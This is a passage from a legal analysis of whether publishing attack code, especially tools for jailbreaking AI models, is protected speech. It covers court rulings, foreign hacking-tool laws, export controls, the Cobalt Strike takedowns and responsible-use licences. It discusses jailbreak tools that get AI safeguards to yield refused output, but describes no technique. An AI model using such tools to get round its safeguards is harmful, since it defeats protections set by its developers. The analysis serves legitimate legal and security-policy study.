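In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Eric Corley* (2001), Judge Newman agreed with Corley that DeCSS was speech, even as object code, because experienced programmers could learn from reading it. But the law applied to DeCSS only because the program could also unlock DVDs. Newman compared it to a skeleton key with a slogan written on it. Banning such keys would also suppress the slogan, but the government would be banning them because they open jail cells. He therefore found the law content-neutral and applied intermediate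 scrutiny.

The court found that the government had a substantial interest in protecting copyrighted films, and that this interest had nothing to do with what DeCSS taught programmers. Corley's best argument was that the government could punish people who copied films instead of restricting the code. Newman replied that a content-neutral law need not use the least restrictive means. Corley also had not suggested a way to let programmers read DeCSS without letting everyone else run it.

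Corley's supporters had compared code to a recipe, which does nothing until someone reads it and cooks. Newman rejected this because a person can run a program with one click, without understanding it. He also quoted Kaplan's answer to the objection that publishing a tool is different from misusing it. Kaplan thought a program for bypassing access controls would certainly be used once it was online, and that the studios could not trace copies to a source the way pirated books can be traced.

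This is why a court could forbid the posting of code that it agreed was speech. The ruling is probably the most important of the encryption era for anyone who publishes attack code. A jailbreak tool is much closer to DeCSS than to Snuffle because it is software for getting past someone else's safeguard.

The court was lenient about evidence, though, since Kaplan had found only indirect evidence that DeCSS had helped anyone pirate a film, such as a sharp rise in advertisements for pirated DVDs after its release. Martin's opinion in *Junger*, a year earlier, implied that the government would need rather stronger evidence. The two courts used the same test, but a judge who followed Martin's wording closely could reach a different result on similar facts.

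The order also did little to contain DeCSS. Hundreds of websites had posted the program by the end of 1999, and many ignored the studios' letters. Corley obeyed Kaplan's first order to take it down, but he kept linking to other copies, a practice he called "electronic civil disobedience", and urged more sites to post it. The final order restrained an identifiable publisher, but Kaplan admitted when he issued it that DeCSS was still widely available. He hoped the decision would at least warn others.

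### Printed guns and the 2026 ruling

The next big dispute was over computer files published by Defense Distributed, a Texas company. The files let people make firearms with a 3D printer, including a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator. In 2013 the State Department used its arms-export rules to make the company take files down, and the two sides settled in 2018. New Jersey's attorney general sent the company a warning letter that July, and in November the state made it a crime to distribute such files to anyone in New Jersey who was not a licensed or registered gun manufacturer.

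The company complied while it sued. It took the files off its website after the letter and for several months mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards. It put them back online in 2020, but screened visitors and refused the files to people in New Jersey who had no federal firearms licence. The law changed what this company did, but the case does not show how many people in New Jersey got the files from someone else.

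On 12 February 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against the company in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. Judge Krause (2026) accepted that the First Amendment can cover code but held that courts cannot assume it does. The person claiming protection must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. She told judges to consider what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what it communicates, if anything.

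Krause rejected the comparison with a musical score, reasoning that music is always expressive while some code only makes a machine do something. Borrowing an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, she noted that robbing a bank is a very good way to teach someone how to rob one, but nobody has a First Amendment right to commit the robbery. She added that laws against distributing destructive viruses or ransomware are not automatically unconstitutional.

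She never applied this test to the gun files because Defense Distributed had described them so vaguely that she couldn't tell which ones the New Jersey law covered or what they expressed. The company had declined the trial judge's offer to let it add details. The Second Amendment Foundation, which had sued alongside the company, complained in *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) that the dismissal rested largely on technicalities. Everytown Law, which represents a gun-control group that had supported the state, treated the ruling as a broad victory in *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026). The foundation describes the result more accurately, because the court did not decide whether New Jersey's law satisfies the First Amendment. But the new test is more than a technicality, since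 a future publisher will have to produce evidence where the Sixth Circuit would have presumed that source code is speech.

Reactions outside the gun debate were mixed too. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported that the ruling had improved technology companies' chances of getting protection for their code, depending on how much expression judges find in it. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), a law journal commentary, called the ruling both a new test and a new obstacle.

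The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers code that communicates something "without more". New Jersey at first declined to respond, but the court asked it to, which suggests that at least one justice was interested. The state filed its opposition on 25 November (Supreme Court docket, *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey*, 2026). As of early December, the court had not said whether it would take the case.

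### Which rulings bind courts today

A federal appeals court's published ruling binds the trial courts in its own circuit. Judges elsewhere may find it persuasive but need not follow it, and a trial judge's ruling binds no other judge.

| Case | What it decided about code | Where it binds |
|---|---|---|
| *Karn* (1996) | Assumed that code was speech and upheld the export rule | Nowhere |
| *Bernstein* (1996 to 2003) | Trial rulings that code is speech; appeals court withdrew its opinion | Nowhere |
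| *Junger* (2000) | Source code is speech; restrictions face intermediate scrutiny | Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio, Tennessee |
| *Corley* (2001) | Code can be speech, but a court may ban posting it for what it does | Connecticut, New York, Vermont |
| *Defense Distributed* (2026) | The First Amendment covers code only in expressive uses | Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania, US Virgin Islands |

*Bernstein*, the most famous of these cases, therefore left no binding rule in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub are based. A researcher there who published a jailbreak tool could cite *Bernstein* for its reasoning, but a judge could follow *Corley* instead.

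### Speech that helps people commit crimes

None of these cases involved a publisher who wanted someone to commit a crime with the code, a situation covered by a separate line of cases. The Supreme Court held in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) that a state may punish people for advocating crime only if they intend to produce imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. This rule protects a lot of ugly speech, but it gives much less protection to someone who knowingly helps a criminal, even if only with words.

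The leading example is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). Paladin published *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. In 1993 a man who had bought it followed many of its instructions when he murdered a woman, her disabled son and the son's nurse in Maryland for the woman's former husband, who had hired him. The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding the murders, and the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit held that the First Amendment did not prevent a trial. Paladin settled in 1999 and agreed to stop selling the book.

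To get a quick ruling on the constitutional question, Paladin agreed that the court could assume it had intended criminals to use the book and had known they would. Few publishers will ever admit that, so *Rice* is less of a threat to ordinary authors than it sounds. The court also distinguished *Hit Man* from news reports, novels and other works that criminals might happen to copy.

*Hit Man* also carried notices saying that it was for academic study and for information only. The court gave them little weight because the book taught readers, page after page, how to kill people and avoid being caught. A research-only notice on attack code would probably carry more weight if the rest of the project looked like research, with a paper, measurements and advice for defenders. It would carry very little on a tool advertised to people who want to make weapons.

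The Supreme Court took a similar view of intent in *United States v. Hansen* (2023), a case about a law against encouraging or inducing illegal immigration. It upheld the law by reading it to cover only people who intentionally solicit or help with specific unlawful acts. Similarly, a 1999 federal law punishes people who distribute bomb-making instructions intending them to be used in a violent federal crime, or who give them to someone they know is planning one.

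### A law against publishing jailbreak code

Suppose a state restricted "code that may be used to make an AI model give answers its safeguards are meant to refuse". No court has ruled on such a law, so predictions are uncertain, but the cases above give a fair idea of how three versions would fare.

The wording would raise a vagueness problem before a court reached the speech question. Defense Distributed argued that the phrase "may be used" in New Jersey's law was too vague. Krause disagreed, because a jury can decide, as a question of fact, whether a file can program a printer to make a gun. It would be harder for a jury to decide what a model's safeguards "are meant to refuse", because companies change their policies and a jailbreak that works in May may fail in June. The state would do better to name specific harms, such as help with chemical weapons.

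**A licence before publication.** In this version, a researcher must get a state official's approval before posting jailbreak code. The law would probably fail if, like the encryption rules, it had a vague standard, no firm deadline and no court review. A better-drafted law would have some chance. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court allowed a content-neutral permit system for park events without all the *Freedman* safeguards, so long as it had clear standards and effective court review. The state would argue that its law was also content-neutral. Many judges would still see it as censorship, because the official would be reading research and deciding whether the public may have it, rather than scheduling the use of a park.

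The national security exception would not justify a general licensing scheme, because most jailbreaks cause nothing close to immediate and irreparable damage. It might justify an order blocking publication of a particular universal jailbreak, if the government could prove that the jailbreak would give many people working instructions for a biological weapon. In 1979, a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about hydrogen bomb design. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper published similar information.

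Under a ban on publication, nobody would need permission to publish, but the government could prosecute people afterward. Whether the ban survived in court would depend on how much it covered. A ban that included papers explaining a technique would restrict scientific discussion because of its subject, so it would face strict scrutiny and almost certainly fail. The State Department conceded in 1995, after Bernstein had sued, that its rules did not cover his academic paper.

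A ban limited to working code would have a much better chance of being upheld. The state would rely on *Corley* and argue that it was restricting the code because of what it does to a model. In the Third Circuit, the researcher would first have to show that the code was expressive, which should be manageable for readable source code published with a paper. A bare list of jailbreak prompts is harder to classify because the prompts are in plain English but written for a machine. They might count as speech when a researcher prints them as evidence for other researchers, but not when a website sells them to people who only paste them into a chatbot.

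The researcher's best argument would be that the ban burdens too much speech. Defenders use jailbreak tools to test their own models, so the ban would stop a lot of legitimate work unless it had an exception for research, like the DMCA's for encryption research. The researcher could also argue that the ban would do little good while the parts for such tools are already public, as FAR.AI found. That argument would help in a court that followed *Junger*. It would help less in New York, because the *Corley* court upheld the order even though DeCSS was on hundreds of websites. A ban on working code with a real exception for research would probably survive there, but the outcome elsewhere is uncertain.

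**A ban on publishing with intent to aid a crime** would very probably stand. It is consistent with *Rice* and *Hansen*, and it does not cover anyone who publishes in order to study or improve safeguards. Prosecutors would have to prove intent. They could do so against someone who posted a tool on a criminal forum with advice on whom to attack, but seldom against a researcher, even if a criminal later used the researcher's code.

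The law most likely to survive a court challenge would therefore have the least effect on what researchers publish. It would mainly affect people who supply criminals, if the police could identify them. A broader ban would change the behaviour of universities and companies, as New Jersey's law changed Defense Distributed's, but it would not remove copies already in circulation or stop people in other countries from posting new ones.

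### Private companies and foreign law

Courts apply the First Amendment to every level of American government, but it does not bind private companies. GitHub can delete attack code that no legislature could ban, as it did with the ProxyLogon code in 2021, and an AI company can close the account of a researcher who publishes a jailbreak. Someone who licenses code can likewise forbid uses that the government could not. However, officials may not threaten a company into removing speech for them, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024).

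The First Amendment does not protect a publisher from the laws of other countries. Germany and Britain both have criminal laws on hacking tools, and a researcher who lives or works in either country has to follow them, even if the code is stored on an American server and would be lawful to publish in the United States.

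## Laws and lawsuits against hacking tools, 2001 to 2025

Companies hire people to test their networks by trying to break in, and these testers use many of the same programs as criminals. A law banning the programs would hurt the testers most, because they would obey it. Legislatures have therefore mostly punished people who supply a hacking tool for a criminal purpose. Governments have also tried export controls, GitHub has written its own rules, and the software company Fortra sued over pirated copies of its testing tool, Cobalt Strike. Fortra's campaign had the clearest effect on criminals, but it depended on advantages that authors of free attack code seldom have.

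### The Budapest Convention

The British and German laws both follow the Convention on Cybercrime, a treaty that European countries, the United States, Canada and Japan signed in Budapest in November 2001. Members must outlaw breaking into computers, intercepting data, and damaging data or systems. Article 6 also requires them to punish anyone who makes, sells, obtains or distributes a program "designed or adapted primarily" for one of those crimes, if they intend it to be used for one.

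The Council of Europe, the intergovernmental body that drew up the treaty, published a report explaining the drafters' reasons. The drafters feared a black market in hacking tools and wanted to stop the trade before anyone used the tools, much as a 1929 treaty had tried to do with counterfeiting equipment. They meant the article to cover people who put a program online and even people who compile links to it.

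The drafters debated at length how to treat dual-use programs, those with both legitimate and criminal uses. Prosecutors could rarely prove a case if the article covered only programs made exclusively for crime, but if it covered every program, guilt would depend entirely on the accused's intent. As a compromise, the drafters covered programs objectively designed mainly for crime, which they expected would exclude most dual-use tools.

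Even when a program meets this test, the offence requires the supplier to directly intend a crime, so knowing that a stranger might misuse the program is not enough. Article 6 also excludes tools made for authorised testing or for protecting a computer system. A research-only notice therefore has no legal force of its own under the treaty, but a court could treat it as evidence of the program's purpose and its author's intent.

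### Section 3A in Britain

In 2006 Parliament added section 3A to Britain's Computer Misuse Act. The section makes it a crime to make, supply or obtain a program intending it to be used for hacking, or to supply one "believing that it is likely to be used" for hacking. The maximum sentence is two years.

The offence based on belief goes further than the treaty requires, because a supplier can be guilty without wanting anyone to commit a crime. Section 3A also has no exception for research or testing. Much therefore depends on prosecutors, who work from the Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act* guidance. The guidance requires actual belief that criminal use is likely, not just suspicion. Prosecutors should consider what the program does and whether the supplier thought about who would use it, for example by sending it to a closed list of vetted security professionals rather than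 posting it openly. They should also consider whether the developer made it solely for crime, whether it is sold through legitimate channels, and whether many people use it for lawful work.

On this approach, sending code only to people the researcher has checked is better evidence than a notice, because it changes who gets the code. A notice shows at most that the researcher thought about misuse. It could even count against the researcher in court, since a warning that criminals may want the code proves that the researcher foresaw misuse, though foreseeing some misuse is different from believing it is likely.

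The guidance describes two defendants who did far more than publish research. Lewys Martin attacked the websites of Oxford and Cambridge universities and Kent Police. He pleaded guilty to offences including one under section 3A and was sentenced to two years. A teenager named Mudd sold a program for flooding websites with traffic, which he and his customers used in 1.7 million attacks. The Court of Appeal reduced his sentence from two years to 21 months.

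Researchers have campaigned for years for a defence written into the Act. In May 2026 the government announced plans to amend it, but people briefed on the plans told The Record that the defence would be very narrow (*UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*). It would cover only scanning of internet-connected systems, and only by British nationals with a particular accreditation, which about 300 people hold. It would not help someone accused of supplying a tool. When one researcher raised a legal worry with a senior police officer, the officer answered that prosecutors would take the public interest into account. Prosecutors probably would do so for most honest research, but a researcher can't rely on that before uploading code.

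### Section 202c in Germany

Section 202c of Germany's Criminal Code took effect in August 2007. It applies to anyone who prepares a hacking offence by making, obtaining or distributing a program whose purpose is to commit one. The maximum penalty was then one year in prison.

Three people asked the Federal Constitutional Court to review it:

- The manager of a security firm tested clients' networks, sometimes with malicious programs from anonymous hacker forums.
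- A Berlin professor gave his students security tools and put some of them on his website, where anyone could download them. He had heard that a few students misused them.
- A Linux user feared that he was breaking the law simply by installing nmap, a common program for finding the computers on a network and the services they run.

The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told the court that the law had left companies and researchers very unsure of what they could do. It also argued that criminals could still get their tools from foreign websites. Germany's society of computer scientists added that programs don't usually have one clear purpose.

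In May 2009 the Bundesverfassungsgericht declined to take up the complaints (*2 BvR 2233/07*, 2009) because it found that section 202c did not threaten any of the three complainants. It reasoned that a program's "purpose" means what its developer intended, and that this intention must be visible in the program itself or in how the developer promotes it. A program that is merely suitable for crime, or even especially suitable, does not meet this test, so dual-use tools fall outside the law.

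The professor and the Linux user were safe under this reading. The court observed that the professor's name for his programs, "security analysis tools", pointed to a legitimate purpose. A label therefore matters more in Germany than in Britain, because it can help show that the law does not cover the program at all. But nothing else about these tools suggested they were designed for crime, and a label would presumably help much less if the developer advertised the program to thieves.

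The manager's case was harder because some of his programs probably were written for crime. He was still safe because he used them with his clients' permission and so was not preparing an offence. The court suggested that he keep thorough records of his procedures and of each client's consent.

In Germany, someone who supplies malware, meaning a program whose purpose is criminal, can be guilty merely for expecting and accepting that others will use it for crime. The court said that this state of mind is easy to infer when someone gives malware to a group too large to keep track of, for example by posting it freely on the internet. German law therefore leaves room to publish a dual-use tool openly, but publishing malware the same way could lead to a conviction, whatever notice comes with it.

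### Whether these laws cover jailbreak tools

Legislators wrote these laws for programs that help people break into computers or damage them. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot usually has an ordinary account and does not reach anyone else's data, so it is doubtful that jailbreaking counts as illegal access. If it doesn't, a program that automates jailbreaking is not a tool for committing that offence.

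British prosecutors could still argue that an AI company's terms define a user's limits, much as an employer can define an employee's. The House of Lords once held that an employee with permission to open certain customer accounts broke the law by opening others, provided that her employer had clearly defined the limits of her access. The prosecutors' case would be much stronger if the jailbreak made an AI agent reveal another customer's files. For a tool that only produces forbidden text, these laws are an uncertain basis for prosecution.

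### Export controls on intrusion software

The United States had largely stopped restricting encryption exports by 2000, but in 2013 it and the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control a different kind of code. One target was commercial spyware such as FinFisher, which its makers sold to governments. The Arrangement is a group of about forty countries that agrees on lists of military and dual-use goods, and each member then writes its own export rules.

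The members defined "intrusion software" roughly as software that evades or defeats a computer's protections in order to take data or make the computer run someone else's instructions. They placed export controls on the systems used to generate, operate or deliver intrusion software, and on the "technology" for developing it, which in export law includes know-how such as technical explanations. They did not control the intrusion software itself, partly so that researchers could still exchange samples.

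Many security researchers thought this would still interfere with their work. To report a flaw properly, a researcher often has to explain how an attacker could exploit it, and the same explanation could help someone develop intrusion software. If the company responsible for the flaw was abroad, the researcher might need a government licence to warn it. Just Security, a law and policy site, doubted that countries could write rules that covered FinFisher without also covering information about vulnerabilities or programs that install updates automatically.

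These objections grew louder in May 2015, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2015), the part of the US Commerce Department that handles export controls, proposed its own version of the controls. The proposal had no licence exception for security research. According to Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, Symantec, FireEye and other security companies said that the definition of intrusion software was broad enough to cover legitimate products, including some that protect computers by changing how other programs run.

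The companies and researchers largely won. The US government dropped the proposal and went back to the other Wassenaar members in 2016 and 2017 to renegotiate the text. The Bureau of Industry and Security later listed three significant changes, published in December 2017:

- The controls on hardware and software now referred to "command and control", to focus on tools for operating intrusion software remotely.
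- The control on technology no longer covered information exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack.
- The control on software no longer covered products designed only to deliver updates.

The American rule came out in October 2021 and took effect the following March. Its new licence exception lets companies send the controlled items to most countries without applying for a licence. *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, describes a rule that restricts malicious uses and certain countries and governments but broadly permits legitimate security work.

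American export regulations generally don't cover software that its author publishes for anyone to download, much as they no longer cover public encryption code. The rule can therefore apply to a company that sells an intrusion tool to a foreign police force, but not to a researcher who posts a similar tool online. This makes sense as a way to restrain the spyware trade, but less so as a way to keep tools from criminals, because a researcher may have to check the rules before privately sending controlled code to one trusted colleague abroad but not before publishing it.

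### GitHub and the ProxyLogon code

In March 2021, the Vietnamese researcher Nguyen Jang posted the ProxyLogon attack code on GitHub, about a week after Microsoft had released patches for its Exchange software. GitHub removed the code within hours, which was faster than any export licence or prosecution. It didn't need a court order or proof that Jang intended harm.

Critics objected that patches were already available and that GitHub carried attack code for plenty of other companies' products. Because Microsoft owns GitHub, the removal looked like favouritism. These were fair points, but many organisations had not yet installed the patches and attackers were breaking into their servers, so code published a week after the patches could still do a lot of damage.

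GitHub published a draft of a new policy in April, took comments from researchers, and adopted the final version in June. The policy narrows the grounds for removal and lets authors appeal. It also suggests that authors give a contact address so that people can bring complaints to them before going to GitHub.

Under this policy, whether GitHub removes code depends mostly on how others are using it. A researcher doesn't need a research-only notice to keep a legitimate project online, and a notice wouldn't protect code that had become part of an attack campaign. Removal affects only GitHub's copy, so it mainly stops casual users.

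### Cobalt Strike

Security testers use Cobalt Strike, first released in 2012, to imitate an intruder already inside a network and to control the affected computers from a remote server. Fortra, which bought the product in 2020, vets its customers and requires them to follow usage restrictions and export controls. This is much stricter than a notice on a public web page, because buyers must identify themselves and pay before they get the program.

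Criminals got the program anyway by obtaining older versions, disabling the licence checks and sharing the "cracked" copies. According to Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023), ransomware linked to cracked copies was used in more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in more than 19 countries. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. These attacks delayed test results and chemotherapy. Attackers also used cracked copies against Ireland's health service and the government of Costa Rica, and Microsoft saw hackers acting for Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran use them.

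Vetting probably kept many unsuitable buyers away, but one leaked copy could supply any number of people Fortra would have turned down. Fortra sent hundreds of copyright notices and took other legal action, according to The Record's *Microsoft, Fortra get legal permission to counter Cobalt Strike abuse*. Abuse of Cobalt Strike was still widespread in 2023, when the company began a more ambitious effort with Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a group through which healthcare organisations share information about security threats.

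On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York allowed the three partners to disrupt the servers and internet addresses that criminals were using. The partners did not know who the criminals were. They relied partly on copyright, arguing that the criminals had altered and abused code belonging to Fortra and Microsoft. The order let the partners notify internet providers and national computer emergency teams, who helped take the servers offline. Once a server was offline, its operator lost contact with the victims' computers.

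Police forces were running their own investigation, called Operation Morpheus and led by Britain's National Crime Agency. In July 2024 they gave internet providers in 27 countries a list of 690 addresses associated with criminal use of Cobalt Strike, and the providers took down 593 of them. Fortra and its partners also seized more than 200 domain names. By early 2025, they were getting newly detected servers offline in less than a week on average in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide.

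### The 80 percent figure

In March 2025, Bob Erdman and Peter Ceelen of Fortra announced in *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* that the number of unauthorised copies "observed in the wild" had fallen by 80 percent in two years. Fortra had a commercial interest in good news about its product, and it did not publish the underlying counts or explain how it searched for copies.

The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* describes a fall in "malicious use", but Fortra had counted copies rather than attacks. A single copy can be used in many attacks, and some criminals may have learned to hide their servers from Fortra's searches. The campaign very likely did cause a large fall, because the partners removed hundreds of servers and sped up their removals, but it is hard to say whether the true fall was 80 percent or 60 percent.

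It is even harder to know how much the campaign reduced crime overall. In ITPro's *Cobalt Strike abusers have been dealt a hammer blow*, Erdman said Fortra had expected attackers to change their methods, "and that has proven to be true". He thought some would move their servers to countries where Fortra and the police had less reach, and others might turn to competing tools. Some had started switching tools before the court order. In August 2022, Microsoft reported that state hackers and ransomware groups were adopting Sliver, a free and open-source program that does much the same job as Cobalt Strike.

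Even a partial switch has some value, because criminals have to learn a new tool and may make mistakes with it. But nobody has published an estimate of how many attacks the campaign prevented rather than shifted to other software.

### What Fortra had that free attack code lacks

Fortra could pay for investigators and lawyers, and had good reason to, because criminal use damaged the reputation of a product it sold. Microsoft brought more money and long experience of similar lawsuits. A graduate student who posts jailbreak code earns nothing from it, may have changed jobs by the time someone misuses it, and probably wouldn't know how to start a lawsuit. A university could afford to sue but would gain little by winning.

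Cobalt Strike's users also run control servers, which investigators can detect from outside and trace to a hosting company. Attack code for AI models needs no such server. It can run on a laptop and send requests to a hosted model, and normally only the model's developer can notice them. If the target is an open-weight model on the user's own computer, outsiders may have no way to detect the attack.

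The court order helped because the hosting companies could act even when nobody knew the criminals' names. The developer of a hosted model can already do this by closing an account, without asking a judge. Microsoft has also sued people who sold access to its AI services with tools for bypassing the safeguards. In both situations the company under attack enforces the restriction, and it can do so whether or not the author of the code attached any conditions.

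A copyright claim is the advantage a researcher could most easily acquire. Fortra had a claim against criminals who had never signed an agreement, because they copied Cobalt Strike without permission. Researchers usually release free code under licences that let anyone copy it for any purpose, so a criminal who downloads it does not infringe copyright. A licence that forbids harmful uses could give the researcher a claim, but not the means to pursue it.

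## Responsible-use licences for AI, 2018 to 2026

Common free-software licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, let people use code for any purpose. In 2018, AI researchers proposed the Responsible AI Licence (RAIL), which lets people copy a model or program but forbids a list of harmful uses. Tens of thousands of AI models now carry one. Henderson and Lemley doubt that many of these licences would hold up in an American court, because copyright probably doesn't cover the models themselves (*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, 2025). Copyright does cover attack code that a person has written, so a licence for that code has a firmer legal basis. Even so, the licence gives the researcher who wrote the code more control over who republishes it than over what people do with it.

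### The terms of a RAIL licence

Open RAIL-M, a licence published by the research project that built the language model BLOOM (BigScience, 2022), shows how responsible-use licences work. Its second paragraph gives everyone permanent, irrevocable permission to copy, change and share the model free of charge, subject to the licence's terms. A separate patent permission ends if the user brings a patent lawsuit over the model, but no clause ends either permission because the user has put the model to a forbidden use.

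The fifth paragraph of BigScience's licence forbids the uses listed in a thirteen-entry attachment. Users may not break any law with the model, exploit children, harass people or spread false information to harm someone. They also may not use it to give medical advice or to predict whether somebody will commit a crime. The list doesn't mention hacking or weapons, so to enforce the licence against such a use, BigScience would usually have to show that it broke a law.

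The fourth paragraph requires anyone who shares the model, or a modified version of it, to include the same use restrictions in their own terms "as an enforceable provision" and to give recipients a copy of the licence. If a start-up modifies the model and sells access to it, for example, its customers should face the same restrictions as the start-up. The start-up can otherwise choose its own terms for its changes.

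The licence also reserves a right to restrict misuse remotely. BigScience could do this for a model on its own servers, but not for a copy on someone else's computer.

### Versions for models and for source code

The letters after a RAIL licence's name show what it covers: D for data, A for applications, M for models and S for source code. The RAIL Initiative, which publishes the licences, calls a licence "open" if it allows free reuse, including by businesses, for any purpose it does not forbid. Other RAIL licences can limit use to research or forbid sharing modified versions.

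A researcher who wants to restrict the use of published attack code needs a Responsible AI Licence (RAIL) that covers source code, marked by an "S" in its name. A model licence attached to a jailbreak tool would probably restrict nothing. The BigScience licence, for example, applies its restrictions to trained models and anything derived from them, and exempts the source code that comes with a model from the duty to pass those restrictions on. BLOOM's own licence also left the underlying code free of use restrictions because, as the RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* explains, BigScience had obtained that code under standard open-source terms.

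Researchers with papers accepted by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which runs one of the field's main conferences, have had a better option since April 2023, when AAAI's *RAIL License* (2023) announced that they could release code and trained models under licences written for academic papers. RAIL Initiative's *AI Pubs RAIL Licenses* lists four of these: an open and a research-use licence for models, and the same pair for source code. The research-use licence for source code comes closest to a research-only notice backed by legal terms.

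The RAIL Initiative advises programmers to refer to the source-code licence in every file, and preferably in every function. People often copy one useful file out of a project, and the reference stays in the copy unless they delete it. Some projects outside academia have also adopted source-code versions of the licence. ccBT (2025), a file-sharing program, has a RAIL licence that covers its application, model and source code.

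The standard lists of banned uses don't fit attack code well because they mostly address what a model might produce. Some licences add entries for particular kinds of model. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) reports a ban on generating malware in a licence for models that write code. The author of a jailbreak tool could likewise ban running it against a model without the model developer's permission. But independent researchers often have no such permission, so the ban would rule out much of the testing the tool was meant for. Meta's terms for Llama 3.2 forbid bypassing its safeguards and make no exception for good-faith research. Henderson and Lemley warn that terms like these may deter honest researchers without stopping anyone else.

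### Conditions and promises

Copyright gives the owner of a program control over copying, changing and distributing it, and a licence is the owner's permission to do those things. If the permission depends on a condition, someone who copies the program without meeting that condition has no permission, and the owner can sue for infringement. A licence may also contain promises, which lawyers call covenants. Someone who breaks one still has permission to copy, so the owner can sue only for breach of contract.

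*Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) established that a free licence can set conditions enforceable under copyright law. Robert Jacobsen ran a project that gave away software for controlling model trains. Its licence let people copy and change the files provided that they kept the copyright notices and described their changes. Matthew Katzer's company put some of the files into a commercial product without doing either. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that these terms were "enforceable copyright conditions", relying partly on the words "provided that" and partly on authors' interest in controlling how others change and share their work, even if they charge nothing for it.

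Two years later, *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* limited which licence conditions can be enforced through copyright law. MDY sold a program that played the online game World of Warcraft while the player was away. Blizzard's terms forbade such programs, and Blizzard argued that players who ran one were infringing its copyright. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit disagreed, holding that breaking a licence term is infringement only if the term is connected to one of the copyright owner's rights, such as copying or distribution. Otherwise, the court reasoned, a software company could turn any behaviour it disliked into copyright infringement.

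The BigScience licence lets people distribute copies "provided that" they pass the restrictions on. That is the wording of a condition, as in *Jacobsen*, and distribution is one of the copyright owner's rights. The list of forbidden uses, however, begins "You agree not to use", which sounds like a promise. Even if it were worded as a condition, a ban on harassing people or making weapons would have little to do with copying. Under a source-code licence written the same way, reposting attack code without the list would probably infringe copyright, but using the code to get bomb-making instructions probably would not.

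A researcher could try to tie the ban more closely to copying by allowing people to copy the code only for research. Someone who downloads it to commit fraud would then be copying it without permission. Henderson and Lemley note that software developers already enforce non-commercial-use restrictions in a similar way. This makes the research-use RAIL licence look stronger than a list of forbidden uses, although someone who downloads the code for research and misuses it a year later would be a harder case.

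### Agreement by download

If an infringement claim fails, the researcher can still sue for breach of contract, but must show that the user agreed to the terms. The Ninth Circuit enforces online terms that users clicked to accept, and refuses to enforce terms that are only posted on a website. Sign-in pages that mention terms fall in between. Downloading code from GitHub usually involves no click of acceptance, and the licence is just one of the files.

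The chip company AMD tries to solve this problem in its licence for *Micro-World [Open RAIL-MSD]*, which covers a model, source code and data. The licence states in capital letters that anyone who accesses or downloads the material agrees to the terms, but a court would still ask whether the user had fair notice of them. Meta handles the problem better for official downloads of Llama by requiring people to click to accept its terms first.

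Requiring users to click to accept a licence does not help when they get the model elsewhere. Henderson and Lemley say that people regularly re-upload models with the licence changed or missing. Someone who downloads such a copy has not agreed to the original terms, so the contract does not bind them. Copyright still does, so it matters a great deal whether a term is a condition of the copyright licence or only a promise.

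Federal copyright law can also override a contract claim that is effectively a copyright claim. Courts disagree about how often this happens. The Seventh Circuit has generally enforced contracts, but in 2022 the Second Circuit rejected a claim by the lyrics site Genius that Google had broken the site's terms by copying lyrics from it. Henderson and Lemley think that bans on harmful use have a better chance than most terms of surviving a copyright challenge, because they protect the public from harm rather than restrict copying.

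Tying a licence's ban to copying helps the infringement claim but makes the contract claim easier to override, and moving the ban away from copying does the reverse.

It may also be unclear who can sue. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023) gives the example of a model that BigScience releases, another company improves, and someone then uses to harass a stranger. The post raises the questions of whether the stranger or BigScience could sue under the licence, and whether BigScience could sue the company for failing to act. With attack code, the injured party might be an AI company, which has more money and more reason to sue than the researcher who released the code. A licence could expressly give AI companies the right to sue, though a researcher might hesitate to give it to the company whose safeguards the code defeats.

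### What the researcher could win

Contract damages normally compensate for a loss. A researcher who gives code away has no sales to lose, so even a clear breach might bring almost no damages. Copyright offers more, because a court can order the infringer to stop and can award "statutory damages" of up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, without proof of any loss.

An American author must register a copyright before suing over it. If the infringement began before registration, the author generally can't get statutory damages or legal fees, unless the registration came within three months of publication. Registration is cheap, but it isn't a normal step in publishing a paper, so few researchers will have done it.

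The easiest remedy is a takedown notice, a demand that a hosting site remove an infringing copy, which requires no lawsuit. In March 2023 Meta sent GitHub notices about unofficial copies of its Llama model. According to Henderson and Lemley, Meta gave up as the model spread and people began to contest the notices. A notice against attack code copied without its licence would have a better legal basis than Meta's, but the researcher would have the same trouble keeping up with new copies.

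### Copyright in model weights

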